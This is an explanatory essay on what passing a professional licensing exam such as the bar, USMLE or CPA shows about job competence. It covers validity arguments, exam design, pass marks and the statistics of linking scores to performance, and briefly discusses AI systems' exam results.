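# What passing a professional licensing exam shows about competence at the job

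## What a licensing exam is and what a pass is taken to mean

A licensing exam is a test that people must pass before a government will let them work in a given occupation. In the United States, lawyers, doctors and accountants all take one. Many states also require licences of barbers, auctioneers and security guards. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates from 2015 that more than 1,100 occupations were licensed and about 30% of American workers needed a licence. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have given some of these exams to AI systems. Some systems passed, and many people besides testing specialists began to ask how much an exam result shows about how someone will do the job.

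### Licensure, certification and the minimum

Licensure is government permission to practise an occupation. State agencies grant most licences, but courts admit lawyers. Certification is a credential, usually voluntary, that a professional body gives, often for a specialty. A doctor with a state licence can practise medicine in general, but has to train further and pass the specialty board's exams to use the title of board-certified plastic surgeon. Some licences are called certification. Teacher certification, as Margolis and colleagues point out, is mandatory and works as a licence, and a certified public accountant (CPA) holds a state licence.

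The usual justification for licensure is that an incompetent practitioner can do lasting harm to people who cannot easily judge competence for themselves. The standard is therefore minimum competence, the lowest level of knowledge and skill at which a new practitioner may safely serve the public. A licensing board wants to identify the people who fall below that line, unlike an employer looking for the best applicant for a job. Kane (2009), writing after eight years as director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit body that develops bar exam content for most of the country, says that a licence does not guarantee excellent performance and is not meant to predict how well its holder will perform.

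Licensing has never been only about protecting the public. The guilds of medieval Europe controlled who could enter a trade, which let them influence prices, and critics make much the same complaint about licences today. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in which Utah's cosmetology board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a licence. A court ruled in her favour because braiding lay outside the board's interest in protecting the public. An exam unrelated to the work would keep people out of a trade without protecting the public.

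### What else a licence requires

The exam is one of several requirements for a licence. Most professions also require an approved course of education and a character check, and many require a period of supervised work. Licence holders then have duties that last as long as the licence does.

In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, Kane treats education and testing as complements. Teachers assess a student over several years and can set a project that takes months, but standards differ between and even within schools. A licensing exam is far more uniform but lasts only a few hours or days. In the character check, boards look for a felony, a serious lie or a history of substance abuse. They aim to catch clear risks, not to find people of unusually good character.

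The supervised experience required for a license varies widely by profession. Accountants need one or two years, depending on their degree. New doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone. Lawyers typically have to meet education and character requirements and pass the bar exam, but don't need supervised experience, so their licensing relies more on the exam.

Professionals also face checks after they are licensed. Many professions require continuing education or retesting. State medical boards investigate patients' complaints and discipline doctors who break the law, and clients and patients can sue for malpractice. The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, therefore describes the bar exam as providing "a piece" of the protection that courts owe the public.

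### Three exams

Most American states and territories use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) to test new lawyers. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two performance tasks. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, these three parts carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the score, on a 400-point scale. In a performance task, the candidate produces a piece of work from a small library of supplied materials, so memory of the law matters less. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) scores the multiple-choice part, and each jurisdiction grades the rest and sets its own pass mark. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the replacement exam in July 2026. The new exam covers skills such as client counselling and negotiation, and takes nine hours instead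 of twelve. The current exam will be held for the last time in February 2028.

Doctors with an MD degree take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, or Steps, spread over their education and training. According to USMLE's *Step exams*, Step 1 covers the basic sciences, Step 2 CK the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 the knowledge needed to treat them without it. Step 3 takes two days and consists of 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer-simulated cases, in which the candidate has up to 10 or 20 minutes to manage each patient. All the state medical boards accept the USMLE, and each board grants its own licences.

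The CPA exam has had its present form since January 2024. *The new CPA Exam, two years in* (McDonough, 2026) describes four sections of four hours each. Auditing, financial reporting, and tax and regulation are compulsory, and candidates choose the fourth section from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. The licence is the same whatever the choice. In most sections, half the score comes from simulations in which candidates do an accountant's work with the documents, messages and data supplied; in information systems the share is 40%. The pass mark is 75 on a scale from 0 to 99, which does not mean 75% of the answers right. Pass rates in 2025 ranged from 42% in financial reporting to 78% in tax planning, but because candidates choose their optional section, the rates are a poor guide to which optional section is hardest.

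### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Testing specialists define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, a high bar exam score may be good evidence that someone can apply general contract law to a written set of facts, but weak evidence that a firm should hire her over someone who scored ten points lower.

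The difference has had legal consequences. In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a New York case that Margolis and colleagues discuss, working teachers lost promotions, full-time posts or their jobs because of their results on a licensing test. The court treated it as, in effect, an employment test. Although the questions were the same, schools were drawing a further conclusion from the answers, and that conclusion needed its own evidence.

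Construct validity is the degree to which a score can be read as a measure of the quality it is said to measure. For a licensing exam, that quality is professional competence, which Kane defines as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgment to solve the kinds of problems that come up in practice. A score can miss part of that competence, or it can reflect something else, such as skill at taking exams or familiarity with the format. A consistent score can still have either fault. Kane gives the example of a stopped watch, which is very consistent but right only twice a day. He advises claiming no more for a score than its use requires, since each added claim needs its own support.

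### Kane's four steps

Michael Kane checks an interpretation of exam results by writing out each step of the reasoning from the answers on the page to the decision about the person, then testing each step. For licensing exams there are four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane, Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane apply this method to licensing in a chapter of Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's *Testing in the Professions* (2017). They hold that if evidence refutes any one step, the whole interpretation fails, however strong the other steps are.

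Suppose that an invented candidate, Joan Pruett, sits the UBE in a state whose pass mark is 266.

**Scoring** turns what she did into numbers. Her multiple-choice answers are scored with a key, and graders mark her essays and performance tasks against a rubric. This step is sound if the key is right, the graders agree with one another, she did not cheat and nothing in the room disrupted her. Her total is 268.

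**Generalization** is the step from her score on one set of questions on one occasion to her standing on all the similar questions the examiners might have set. The two could differ if, for example, an essay covered a topic she had revised the night before. Statisticians adjust for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam and estimate a standard error, the typical amount one person's score would vary between versions. If the standard error were 8 points (an invented figure) and Pruett's true level were exactly 268, she would score below 266 on about four sittings in ten. Kane therefore wants exams like this one to have a reliability coefficient of at least 0.8 and preferably above 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency. Kane, Clauser and Kane add that examiners routinely measure variation between questions but usually ignore variation between days because the data are hard to collect.

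**Extrapolation** is the step from performance on the exam to performance in real work. Pruett has shown she can spot the legal issue in a printed paragraph about a tenant and a landlord. Nobody has watched her deal with a real tenant who arrives angry, with a bag of unsorted letters, and does not mention the one that sets a deadline. The examiners' case for this step is mostly indirect. They survey practitioners to find out what knowledge the work requires, write questions in the form of problems from practice, and look for reasons a score might mislead. Kane and his co-authors concede that answering questions about a practice situation is different from handling one.

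They also point out that failing the exam is much stronger evidence of incompetence than passing is of competence. Someone who cannot apply the law to a simplified problem will very probably struggle with a complicated one. Someone who passes may still lack the conscientiousness, honesty and skill with people that the work requires, none of which the exam measures. They therefore describe the tested knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for good practice.

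The **decision** step compares the score with the pass mark. Pruett scored 268 and the mark is 266, so she passes, and the state admits her if her degree and character check are in order. With the same score, she would have failed in a neighbouring state where the mark is 270. The pass mark depends on a judgment about what score is good enough, and Kane and his co-authors want it high enough to protect the public without shutting out people who are fit to practise.

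*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to the framework for medical educators, advises focusing on the most doubtful assumption in the chain. For licensing exams, that is extrapolation. Examiners can check scoring and generalization with data from the exam itself, but they need evidence from the job to check extrapolation.

Kane argues that a licensing exam needs no proof that it predicts each candidate's performance, because no one has claimed that it does. He has a point, since a driving test is worth having even if it cannot rank drivers. But a state that turns people away to protect the public is assuming that they would, on the whole, have served the public worse than the people it admits. Kane himself calls the difference between those who pass and those who fail "the main issue in evaluating licensure tests", and notes that it cannot be observed directly, because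 those who fail do not get to practise. Researchers can instead compare high passers with low passers. Kane and his co-authors accept that a better record among the high scorers would support the exam's relevance, and researchers have made such comparisons for both lawyers and doctors.

### Two claims about a pass

People outside the testing profession tend to take a pass to mean that a person can do the job, which is a stronger reading than Kane's. A client who sees a licence on the wall reasons this way, and usually has little other evidence. Examiners defend only the weaker claim that someone who fails lacks knowledge the job requires.

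The claim that an AI system which passes a licensing exam can also do the job became widely known when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, credited the model with "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", giving as an example a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. News outlets reported the result the same day. A Fortune report, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), singled out the bar exam among the model's test scores and then immediately discussed the model's limitations.

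In the sentence that introduced the exam result, OpenAI called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and it did not write that the model could practise law. But unlike most tests that AI developers use, a bar exam already had a meaning for the public, who understood that whoever passes may take on clients.

That meaning developed from candidates like Pruett, who also has a law degree, has passed a character check, and can lose her licence if she neglects a client. None of this was true of GPT-4 when it passed. Anyone who concludes from its pass that it could do a lawyer's work is relying on the exam alone, and Kane and his co-authors regard a pass as weaker evidence than a failure.

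## How a job is turned into an exam, and what drops out

A two-day exam can't cover a year of legal or medical practice, so examiners can test only part of it. They survey what practitioners do, decide what the exam will cover, write questions, try them out on candidates and choose a pass mark. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) has published detailed accounts of this work for the NextGen bar exam, which is replacing the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). These accounts show where in the process parts of a lawyer's job are left out.

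Turning a job into an exam can introduce two kinds of fault, which the psychologist Samuel Messick named. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the quality it is supposed to measure. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*, a 2026 guide, describes it as a construct too narrow to cover its own important facets. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have this fault. Construct-irrelevant variance means that candidates' scores differ for reasons unrelated to the quality. It can make a test too hard for some people, such as a slow typist who runs out of time in a law essay, or too easy for others, such as a candidate who knows no law but notices that the longest answer is usually right.

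### Surveying the work

To decide what an exam covers, examiners begin with a practice analysis, a survey of what practitioners do. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes one from 2019, which 14,846 lawyers answered. The survey listed 179 tasks, which respondents rated by how often new lawyers did them and how critical they were. It also listed 77 areas of knowledge and 36 skills and personal characteristics. It was so long that each respondent saw only one of four portions. About a fifth of respondents had been licensed for three years or less, and the rest answered from their experience of working with new lawyers.

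The United States has no central register of lawyers, so NCBE could not draw a random sample and instead let anyone eligible take part. The respondents resembled the profession in race and, mostly, in where they worked, though women were over-represented. New and experienced lawyers agreed closely about tasks and subjects. They agreed less about character and some skills, with new lawyers rating integrity, legal research and interviewing lower than experienced lawyers did.

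A survey of this kind lists a job's tasks separately, although a lawyer, for example, often interviews a client, spots the legal issue and judges the strength of the case at the same time. Its ratings also show how often people do each task but not how often they do it badly, which is what a licensing board most needs to know.

More tasks drop out when examiners apply a threshold. Under a common guideline, a task qualifies for the exam only if at least half of new practitioners perform it. That makes sense for a general licence, but it can exclude less common tasks that cause serious harm when done badly. For example, maintaining a client trust account, where a lawyer holds clients' money, was among the tasks that new lawyers were least likely to perform. The guideline would exclude it, though a lawyer who mishandles such an account can lose a client's savings.

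Some qualities drop out because examiners don't know how to test them. Respondents put integrity and honesty among the five most critical of the 36 skills and characteristics. NCBE accepted their importance but warned that integrity is hard to teach and even harder to assess reliably. It advised the blueprint's developers to consider skills specific to law, such as gathering facts, and general skills they could test in a legal setting. Boards leave honesty mainly to the character check.

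### Drawing up the blueprint

A blueprint sets which skills and subjects an exam covers and how much each one counts. For the new bar exam, a panel of 17 practising lawyers worked on the blueprint over three days of video meetings in summer 2020. According to NCBE's *Phase 3 Report of the Testing Task Force* (2020), the half-of-practitioners guideline had already cut the 179 tasks to 136. The panel merged nine of those and dropped 24 more, mostly because it thought them beyond a new lawyer's work, leaving 103. A similar threshold for importance cut the 77 areas of knowledge to 25, and the panel kept 11.

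The panel set the weights by judgment. Legal research, issue spotting and investigation each got 17.5% of the skills marks, and writing got 14.5%. Counselling clients, negotiating and managing the client relationship got 33% between them. The members ran out of time to agree on weights for the areas of knowledge, so 15 of them sent in recommendations afterwards. Overall they wanted knowledge to carry 60–70% of the exam.

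A second committee, made up of law teachers, bar officials and judges, gave more weight to skills, suggesting they get 50% or 60% of the marks. Both committees used the same survey. Survey data can justify leaving out admiralty law, which ranked near the bottom for importance, but can't determine how many marks a point of contract law should get compared with a well-written letter. Some members of the second committee also strongly doubted that anyone could measure counselling and negotiation objectively and without bias.

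NCBE responded by testing knowledge and skills together. The new exam covers seven skills and eight subjects, and NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) sets out what candidates must know in each subject. Family law is not among the eight, although new lawyers in the survey were more likely than more senior lawyers to practise it. Until February 2028, it will appear only in skills questions that supply the relevant law.

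### Writing the questions

The largest losses come when examiners turn skills into questions. NCBE lists 28 tasks that candidates may have to do on the new exam, and in 22 of them candidates mainly identify something, such as the relevant facts, the weak points in a client's position, or the language in a contract that needs changing. For negotiation, candidates identify terms that could move a settlement forward, but they don't negotiate with anyone. None of the 28 tasks involves speaking to a client, and only three consist of drafting or revising a document such as a letter, a brief or a discovery request.

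Examiners have good reasons for this. They need answers that they can defend if a failed candidate sues and that graders in different states will mark the same way. They also need many questions to make scores consistent, and because time is limited, each question has to be short.

In a typical multiple-choice question, invented here as an example, a bakery signs a contract to buy an oven from a dealer for $18,000, for delivery by 1 March. On 20 February the dealer states in writing that it will not deliver. The bakery, which has paid nothing, promptly buys an equivalent oven elsewhere for $21,000 and sues. The candidate must choose how much the bakery can recover: nothing, because the delivery date had not arrived; $3,000; $18,000; or $21,000. The answer is $3,000, the extra cost of the replacement. The candidate has to know that a seller's clear refusal counts as a breach even before the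 delivery date, and that damages cover the buyer's loss rather than the whole price.

Suppose that Joan Pruett has her licence, and the owner of the bakery comes to tell her that the dealer broke the contract and owes him $21,000. He has a photograph of the first page of the contract but has lost the second. He remembers the dealer's message as a refusal, but when Pruett reads it, she finds a warning that the oven "might not arrive until the middle of March". A warning of delay may not amount to a refusal. If it doesn't, the bakery still had to accept the dealer's oven and may itself have broken the contract. Pruett needs the second page, which might limit what either side can claim. She has to look up how courts in her state treat messages like this one, and whether the owner should have asked the dealer for an assurance before buying elsewhere. Then she has to tell an angry man that he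 may be the one who owes money, and that even a good claim for $3,000 could cost more to pursue than it would bring in. The best next step may be to phone the dealer.

The same rules of law apply in the exam question and in the office. But the exam question includes the conclusion that the dealer "will not deliver," and in the office, reaching that conclusion is most of the lawyer's work. The candidate also knows that one of the four answers is right.

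Performance tasks are closer to actual legal work, and a question on the new exam may require the candidate to identify which facts still need investigating. The exam still supplies the documents and the law she works from, however, and she can trust that they contain what she needs. This matters most for legal research. Looking up case law and statutes was among new lawyers' most frequent work, but five of NCBE's 28 tasks give the candidate a collection of sources at the start. Arrington (2025) examined NCBE's released sample questions and concluded that they did not test legal research effectively.

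### Two lists of what lawyers need

Researchers outside NCBE have tried to describe the job without starting from an exam. *Building a Better Bar* (Merritt and Cornett, 2020) drew on 50 focus groups in 18 locations, with more than 200 participants. The participants were new lawyers and people who had recently supervised one, according to *Better Lawyer Licensing, Part 1* (2021) from IAALS, the legal reform institute that published the study. The researchers derived 12 "building blocks" of minimum competence from these discussions.

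A written exam can test four of the blocks fairly directly: understanding legal processes and sources of law, understanding the threshold concepts of many subjects (the basic ideas needed to make sense of them), interpreting legal materials, and identifying legal issues. With supplied documents it can test part of two others, conducting research and communicating as a lawyer. The remaining six are much harder to see on paper:

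- acting professionally and within the rules of conduct
- interacting effectively with clients
- seeing the "big picture" of a client's matter
- managing a workload responsibly
- coping with the stresses of practice
- continuing to learn on one's own

Most states also require a separate ethics exam, which tests whether candidates know the rules of conduct but cannot test whether they will follow them.

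According to *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, 2024), the bar exams then in use tested fewer than half of the 12. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman also object that candidates must memorise a large body of rules. Research with new lawyers suggests that relying on memory is unnecessary in entry-level practice and even dangerous, since a lawyer who trusts her memory may not check the rule. The three want states to license lawyers through supervised practice, so they have a position to defend, and focus groups capture only what lawyers remember and think important. But NCBE's own survey, which had many times as many respondents, also found research, fact investigation and dealing with clients central to the work. The new exam partly addresses the criticisms by adding skills and supplying more of the law.

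An earlier list by Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, of the University of California, Berkeley, sets a higher standard. It has 26 factors in lawyers' effectiveness, including practical judgment, negotiation, creativity, stress management and networking. NCBE reports that the 36 skills and characteristics in its survey covered nearly all of these factors, and respondents rated almost all 36 as moderately or highly critical. Researchers in Nevada later used the 26 factors to rate practising lawyers.

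Effectiveness takes more than minimum competence, so an exam can reasonably leave out some of these factors. Networking, for example, came near the bottom of the ratings in NCBE's survey, and a lawyer who is bad at it mostly harms herself. But a written exam also mostly doesn't test whether a lawyer can manage her work or listen to a client, and failings in those areas harm other people.

### Trying the questions out

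A question that looks clear to its writer may have two defensible answers, so examiners test questions on candidates before relying on them. In October 2024, NCBE gave a full-length trial version of the new exam to more than 2,000 people who had taken the existing one in July. In trials like this, statisticians look at how many people answer each question correctly, and whether people with high total scores do better on it than people with low ones. If high scorers don't do better, examiners usually rewrite or drop the question.

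Most questions that fail pretesting are badly written, but a question can also fail because it measures something that the rest of the exam does not. If one question measured tact with clients, and tactful candidates knew no more property law than anyone else, the statistics would make it look defective. Pretesting therefore makes an exam more consistent partly by narrowing what it measures.

Pretesting can catch some construct-irrelevant variance. Examiners compare people from different groups who have the same overall score, and if one group does worse on a particular question, its wording may make the answer depend on something other than professional knowledge. The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), which produces licensing exams for social workers, has long been in dispute over group differences. *Monitoring and Removing Scored Test Questions for Biased Functioning* (DeCarlo)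 cites ASWB's report that minority candidates were two to six times more likely to fail its clinical exam. That gap doesn't prove that the exam is at fault, since unequal schooling or less time to study could also produce it. But *Clinical exams in mental health do not meet testing industry standards* (Caldwell, 2024) reports that when ASWB finds that a scored question is biased, it removes the question from later exams without correcting the scores of people who have already answered it.

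*Construct-Irrelevant Variance on the ASWB Clinical Social Work Licensing Exam* repeated a 2010 investigation by Albright and Thyer, this time using ChatGPT, to test whether correct answers on the same clinical exam can be guessed without seeing the questions. ChatGPT was given only the four answer options for each of 50 newly developed questions that ASWB distributes. It averaged 73.3% correct over three rounds, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing.

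With only fifty questions, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the result. The researchers took it as strong evidence of construct-irrelevant variance. Part of the result may instead reflect professional knowledge, because someone who knows the profession's ethics can reject an option that breaches a client's confidence without reading the case. ChatGPT is also unusually good at picking up patterns in wording, so the figure doesn't show how much human candidates gain from the same clues. Still, the result shows that a correct answer to these questions is poor evidence that whoever gave it understood the client's situation. ASWB's *Valid, reliable, and fair assessments* bases the case for validity on practice analysis and expert panels, which can confirm that a question covers the right topic but aren't designed to detect a right answer that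 stands out from the wrong ones.

Other factors unrelated to competence also affect bar exam scores. Merritt and colleagues point to the strict time limits, since NCBE does not claim to measure how fast people work, and to the cost of preparation. Candidates who can pay for a commercial course and study full time for eight to ten weeks have an advantage on the exam that does not benefit their clients.

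### Choosing the pass mark

To choose a pass mark, examiners need to describe someone who only just deserves a licence. In May 2025 NCBE gathered 84 practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar officials for three days to do this. According to The Bar Examiner, they described a "minimally qualified candidate" who knows the core legal concepts, can identify significant issues, can do basic research and writes at a functional level. This person might still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment, but the licence does not require her to get it, since most states let new lawyers practise alone from the first day.

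The panel used a different method on each day:

1. **Multiple-choice questions.** In the modified Angoff method, each panelist estimates what share of minimally qualified candidates would answer each question correctly. If a panelist's estimates for four questions are 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, her pass mark for those four is the average, 65%. The panelists discussed their estimates and then made them again.
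2. **Written answers.** Panelists read real answers from the trial exam and picked two that seemed to them only just good enough. Graders had already scored these answers, but the panelists did not know the scores. If the two had scored 3 and 4, the threshold would lie between those scores.
3. **A check on the outcome.** In the Hofstee method, panelists state the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would consider reasonable. The answers act as limits in case the other methods have produced a standard that is too harsh or too lenient.

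The three methods gave similar results, which suggests that the panel applied a consistent idea of competence. Nobody checked that idea against the work of lawyers who had scored just above or just below the threshold, so the results do not show that it was correct. More than two-thirds of the panelists had held a licence for at least 16 years, and people with that much experience may find it hard to remember what a beginner can do. Merritt and her co-authors add that professionals may set the threshold too high because they value excellence.

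NCBE then combined the panel's judgments with a statistical comparison of scores on the old and new exams and with modelled pass rates. It recommended a pass mark between 610 and 620 on the new exam's scale of 500 to 750. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches that range point for point to the old one, from 610 for a UBE score of 260 to 620 for a score of 270. The exam's content changed a good deal, but states could still choose from the same range of standards.

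Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark for the UBE, and NCBE lists marks from 260 to 270 out of 400. Eight states, including Minnesota and Utah, use 260. New York, New Jersey and Illinois are among those at 266, and 18 states, including Texas and Pennsylvania, use 270. Pruett's 268 would pass in New York but not in Texas. The mark is higher in Texas because its authorities have chosen to turn more people away, not because contracts are harder to read there. When NCBE consulted the profession, some people wanted a common standard and others wanted each state to keep its own.

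States also change their pass marks. NCBE records that in 2023 Alaska lowered its mark from 280 to 270 and Colorado lowered its mark from 276 to 270. For February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court cut the state's mark to 260 and allowed people who had failed there with scores between 260 and 265 since July 2020 to apply for admission without retaking the exam. Illinois, which used 266 on the old exam, has raised its mark to 620 on the new one, the equivalent of 270, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*.

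### How strong subjects make up for weak ones

A single pass mark also hides where a candidate is weak. The bar exam uses compensatory scoring, in which examiners add up the parts and compare only the total with the pass mark. Suppose an exam has seven equally weighted subjects and a pass mark of 60%. A candidate who scores 68% in six of them and 30% in the seventh averages (6 × 68 + 30) ÷ 7, or 62.6%, and passes. If the seventh subject is real property and the questions have four options, she did barely better than guessing, but her licence still allows her to handle the sale of someone's house.

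The alternative to a single combined score is conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate must pass every part separately. The committee that advised NCBE on the design was split between the two. Most members eventually favoured a compromise of one combined score with a minimum for each of two components. NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force* recommended a single combined score without those minimums, on the grounds that the exam would test knowledge and skills together and that the total reflects overall proficiency.

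Another argument for combining scores is that luck affects a single subject score more than the total, because the subject score rests on fewer questions. Suppose a well-prepared candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of seven subject tests, and her luck in one is unrelated to her luck in the others. Her chance of passing all seven at the first attempt is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%, so conjunctive scoring would fail her about three times in ten.

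Lawyers can reduce the risk by declining work in their weak subjects, but only about 18% of the lawyers in NCBE's survey worked in a single practice area. A client with a property dispute cannot know that his lawyer passed because her strong answers in torts and evidence made up for weak ones in property. The CPA exam is partly conjunctive because accountants must pass each of its four sections, but good answers can still make up for bad ones within a section.

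## Why a link between exam scores and job performance is hard to measure

Researchers can mostly study only people who passed the exam, because licensing exists to keep the others from practicing. This makes it hard to check whether the people a pass mark turns away would have served the public badly. One way to find out would be to license everyone who takes the exam, follow their work for a few years and see whether those with low scores did worse. Researchers also have to decide what counts as good work, and measure it in jobs where competent observers often disagree.

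### Present competence or future performance

Some examiners think they don't need to check scores against job performance. Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, argued this in The Bar Examiner in November 2009, after someone complained to her that researchers had neglected whether bar exam scores predict success as a lawyer. Case wrote that the exam assesses how well candidates apply their knowledge and skills to the problems in front of them, and "does not attempt to predict their performance in the future". She contrasted it with the LSAT, the law school admission test, which is meant to predict performance and which researchers can check against first-year grades.

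Case gave four reasons why predicting job performance would be an unreasonable goal for the bar exam. Lawyers' work is so varied that any measure of success covering all of it would be vague. People who fail never practise, so their job performance can't be measured. If many new lawyers did poor work, the exam itself might be fine but the pass mark too low. And lawyers who know the law can still let clients down by missing deadlines, drinking or lying, sometimes because of problems that began long after the exam.

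Although the link is hard to measure, licensing still rests on the assumption that people who fail would do worse work. Case makes that assumption in the same column when she writes that a lack of competence would harm a lawyer's practice and put clients at risk. Kane makes it too, writing that candidates with low scores, particularly those below the pass mark, "will have substantial difficulties performing adequately in practice".

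Case's point about the pass mark can also be answered. A researcher can test whether lawyers who scored 330 do better work than lawyers who scored 280, and the result is evidence about the exam regardless of where the state sets its pass mark.

Instead of such comparisons, Case recommends that experts and new lawyers review the questions, and that examiners look for irrelevant influences on scores, such as handwriting. She also reports that bar exam scores correlate with LSAT scores and law school grades. This evidence is useful, but it compares the exam with professional opinion and academic results, not with how people who took the exam later did their jobs.

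### Deciding what counts as good work

Researchers compare exam scores with a measure of job performance, which they call the criterion. By the standard Kane applies to exams, the criterion needs its own validity argument. Anyone who judges lawyers by their income, for example, has to show that higher-earning lawyers serve their clients better. Case rules out income and awards as clearly inappropriate. Kane objects that the records easiest to obtain, of disciplinary action and financial success, depend more on character and personal qualities than on the competence that a licensing exam measures. So the bar exam might still be sound even if its scores did not predict which lawyers face discipline, since a lawyer who steals from clients usually knows the rule against it.

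If examiners reject every measure of job performance that researchers can obtain, no result could ever count as evidence against the exam. To avoid this, examiners and critics would have to agree on a measure before seeing the results.

Most research on tests and jobs uses ratings by supervisors, who see a lot of the work but don't agree closely about it. The reliability of these ratings is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relationship. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite an average reliability of 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other staff. They also cite an older analysis that found 0.48 for complex jobs and 0.60 for simple ones. Lawyers and doctors do complex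 work, so a figure near 0.5 is a reasonable guess for them.

Agreement can be much worse. Kane describes a study in which one observer rated a medical student attending to a patient, and a second observer rated the same student in a different situation. Their ratings agreed no more often than they would by chance.

Measures of job performance are more reliable when output can be counted. When researchers recorded how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute, the figures for any two weeks correlated at about 0.80, and a measure combining four weeks had a reliability of 0.95. Few parts of a lawyer's work are as easy to count. A reliable measure can also be wrong, since two supervisors who both favour confident people will agree even if their ratings are inaccurate.

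Results at work also depend on more than one person's competence. Margolis and colleagues point out that patients' care depends on many things, including whether they follow advice and how well the staff work together. Researchers who compare doctors by their patients' deaths therefore have to allow for such differences, including how ill the patients were. Candidates also try as hard as they can for the day or two of an exam, but their effort at work rises and falls over the years. Psychologists distinguish maximum from typical performance for this reason. An exam could measure the best that someone can do and still be a poor guide to how she usually works.

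### The people who never practise

Margolis and colleagues describe the "gold standard" of evidence as showing that people who pass an exam work competently and people who fail do not. They consider this impossible for a licensing exam but feasible for voluntary certification, because doctors without a specialty certificate can still treat patients. But certified and uncertified doctors may work in different places and treat different patients, so the exam may not explain a difference in their results.

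Researchers can observe some low scorers at work. Because pass marks differ between states, some lawyers practise in one state with scores that would have failed them in another. Many people who fail the exam pass on a later attempt, and researchers can include them by using first-attempt scores. Some of those later passes are luck, since each new attempt gives a candidate below the standard another chance to score above it. But researchers cannot observe the work of people who never pass anywhere, who are the people the exam is meant to keep out.

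The absence of people who failed also weakens the correlation among those who passed, an effect called range restriction. A fitness test would be quite useful for predicting which members of the public could finish a marathon, but much less useful for predicting the order in which the fifty fastest runners will finish. All fifty are so fit that the differences between them are small, and pacing or a bad night's sleep matters more.

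### Correcting a correlation

Statisticians have had formulas for both problems since the early 1900s. For an unreliable criterion, they divide the observed correlation, *r*, by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

*r*₁ = *r* ÷ √reliability

To correct for range restriction, researchers need *U*, the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average.

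*r*₂ = (*U* × *r*₁) ÷ √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*₁²)

Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for unreliability in the ratings first, because that reliability is also estimated only from people already in the job.

Suppose that in a study of licensed lawyers, bar exam scores and supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.15. The ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the spread of scores among all candidates is 1.5 times the spread among those who passed. Dividing 0.15 by √0.5 corrects for the unreliable ratings and gives 0.212. Multiplying that by 1.5 and dividing by √(1 + 1.25 × 0.045), or 1.028, corrects for the narrower spread among those who passed and gives 0.31, about twice the original correlation.

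A correlation is easier to judge as a chance of ranking two people correctly. If scores and performance follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is also the better performer is:

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

For a correlation of 0.31 this is about 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The uncorrected 0.15 gives about 55%.

A licensing board has more reason to care about a pair in which one candidate passed and the other failed. If the exam alone decides who passes, a *U* of 1.5 corresponds to a pass rate of a little under two-thirds. On the same assumptions, candidates who failed would on average perform about half a standard deviation worse than those who passed. A randomly chosen passer would outperform a randomly chosen failer about 64% of the time, and in the other 36% of cases the state would have licensed the weaker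 candidate. Such an exam would raise the general standard of practice, but a great many of those who failed would have done better than some of those who passed.

The formula for range restriction works only if a rise in score goes with the same average rise in performance everywhere on the scale. Nobody can check this below the pass mark, because people with those scores don't practise. Kane casts doubt on it by arguing that beyond the level that practice requires, more mastery of what the exam covers does not necessarily make anyone better at the job. If he is right, the correlation among licensed people could be zero even though the exam kept out people who knew too little to practise. But it would also be zero if the exam had nothing to do with the job at any level, and a study of licensed people alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

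Correcting a correlation doesn't make it more certain either. If the invented study had covered 100 lawyers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.05 to 0.34. The same corrections widen that interval to about −0.10 to 0.63, which ranges from no link to a very strong one. A study would need roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15, so small studies that find no link are weak evidence that an exam is useless.

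### How well employers' tests predict performance

Employers' tests give a sense of how large a correlation to expect. Psychologists call the correlation between a test and job performance the test's validity, a narrower use of the word than Kane's. For years their standard summary was a 1998 paper by Schmidt and Hunter, which compiled pooled results from many studies of each hiring method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that the relationships were "considerably lower than previously thought".

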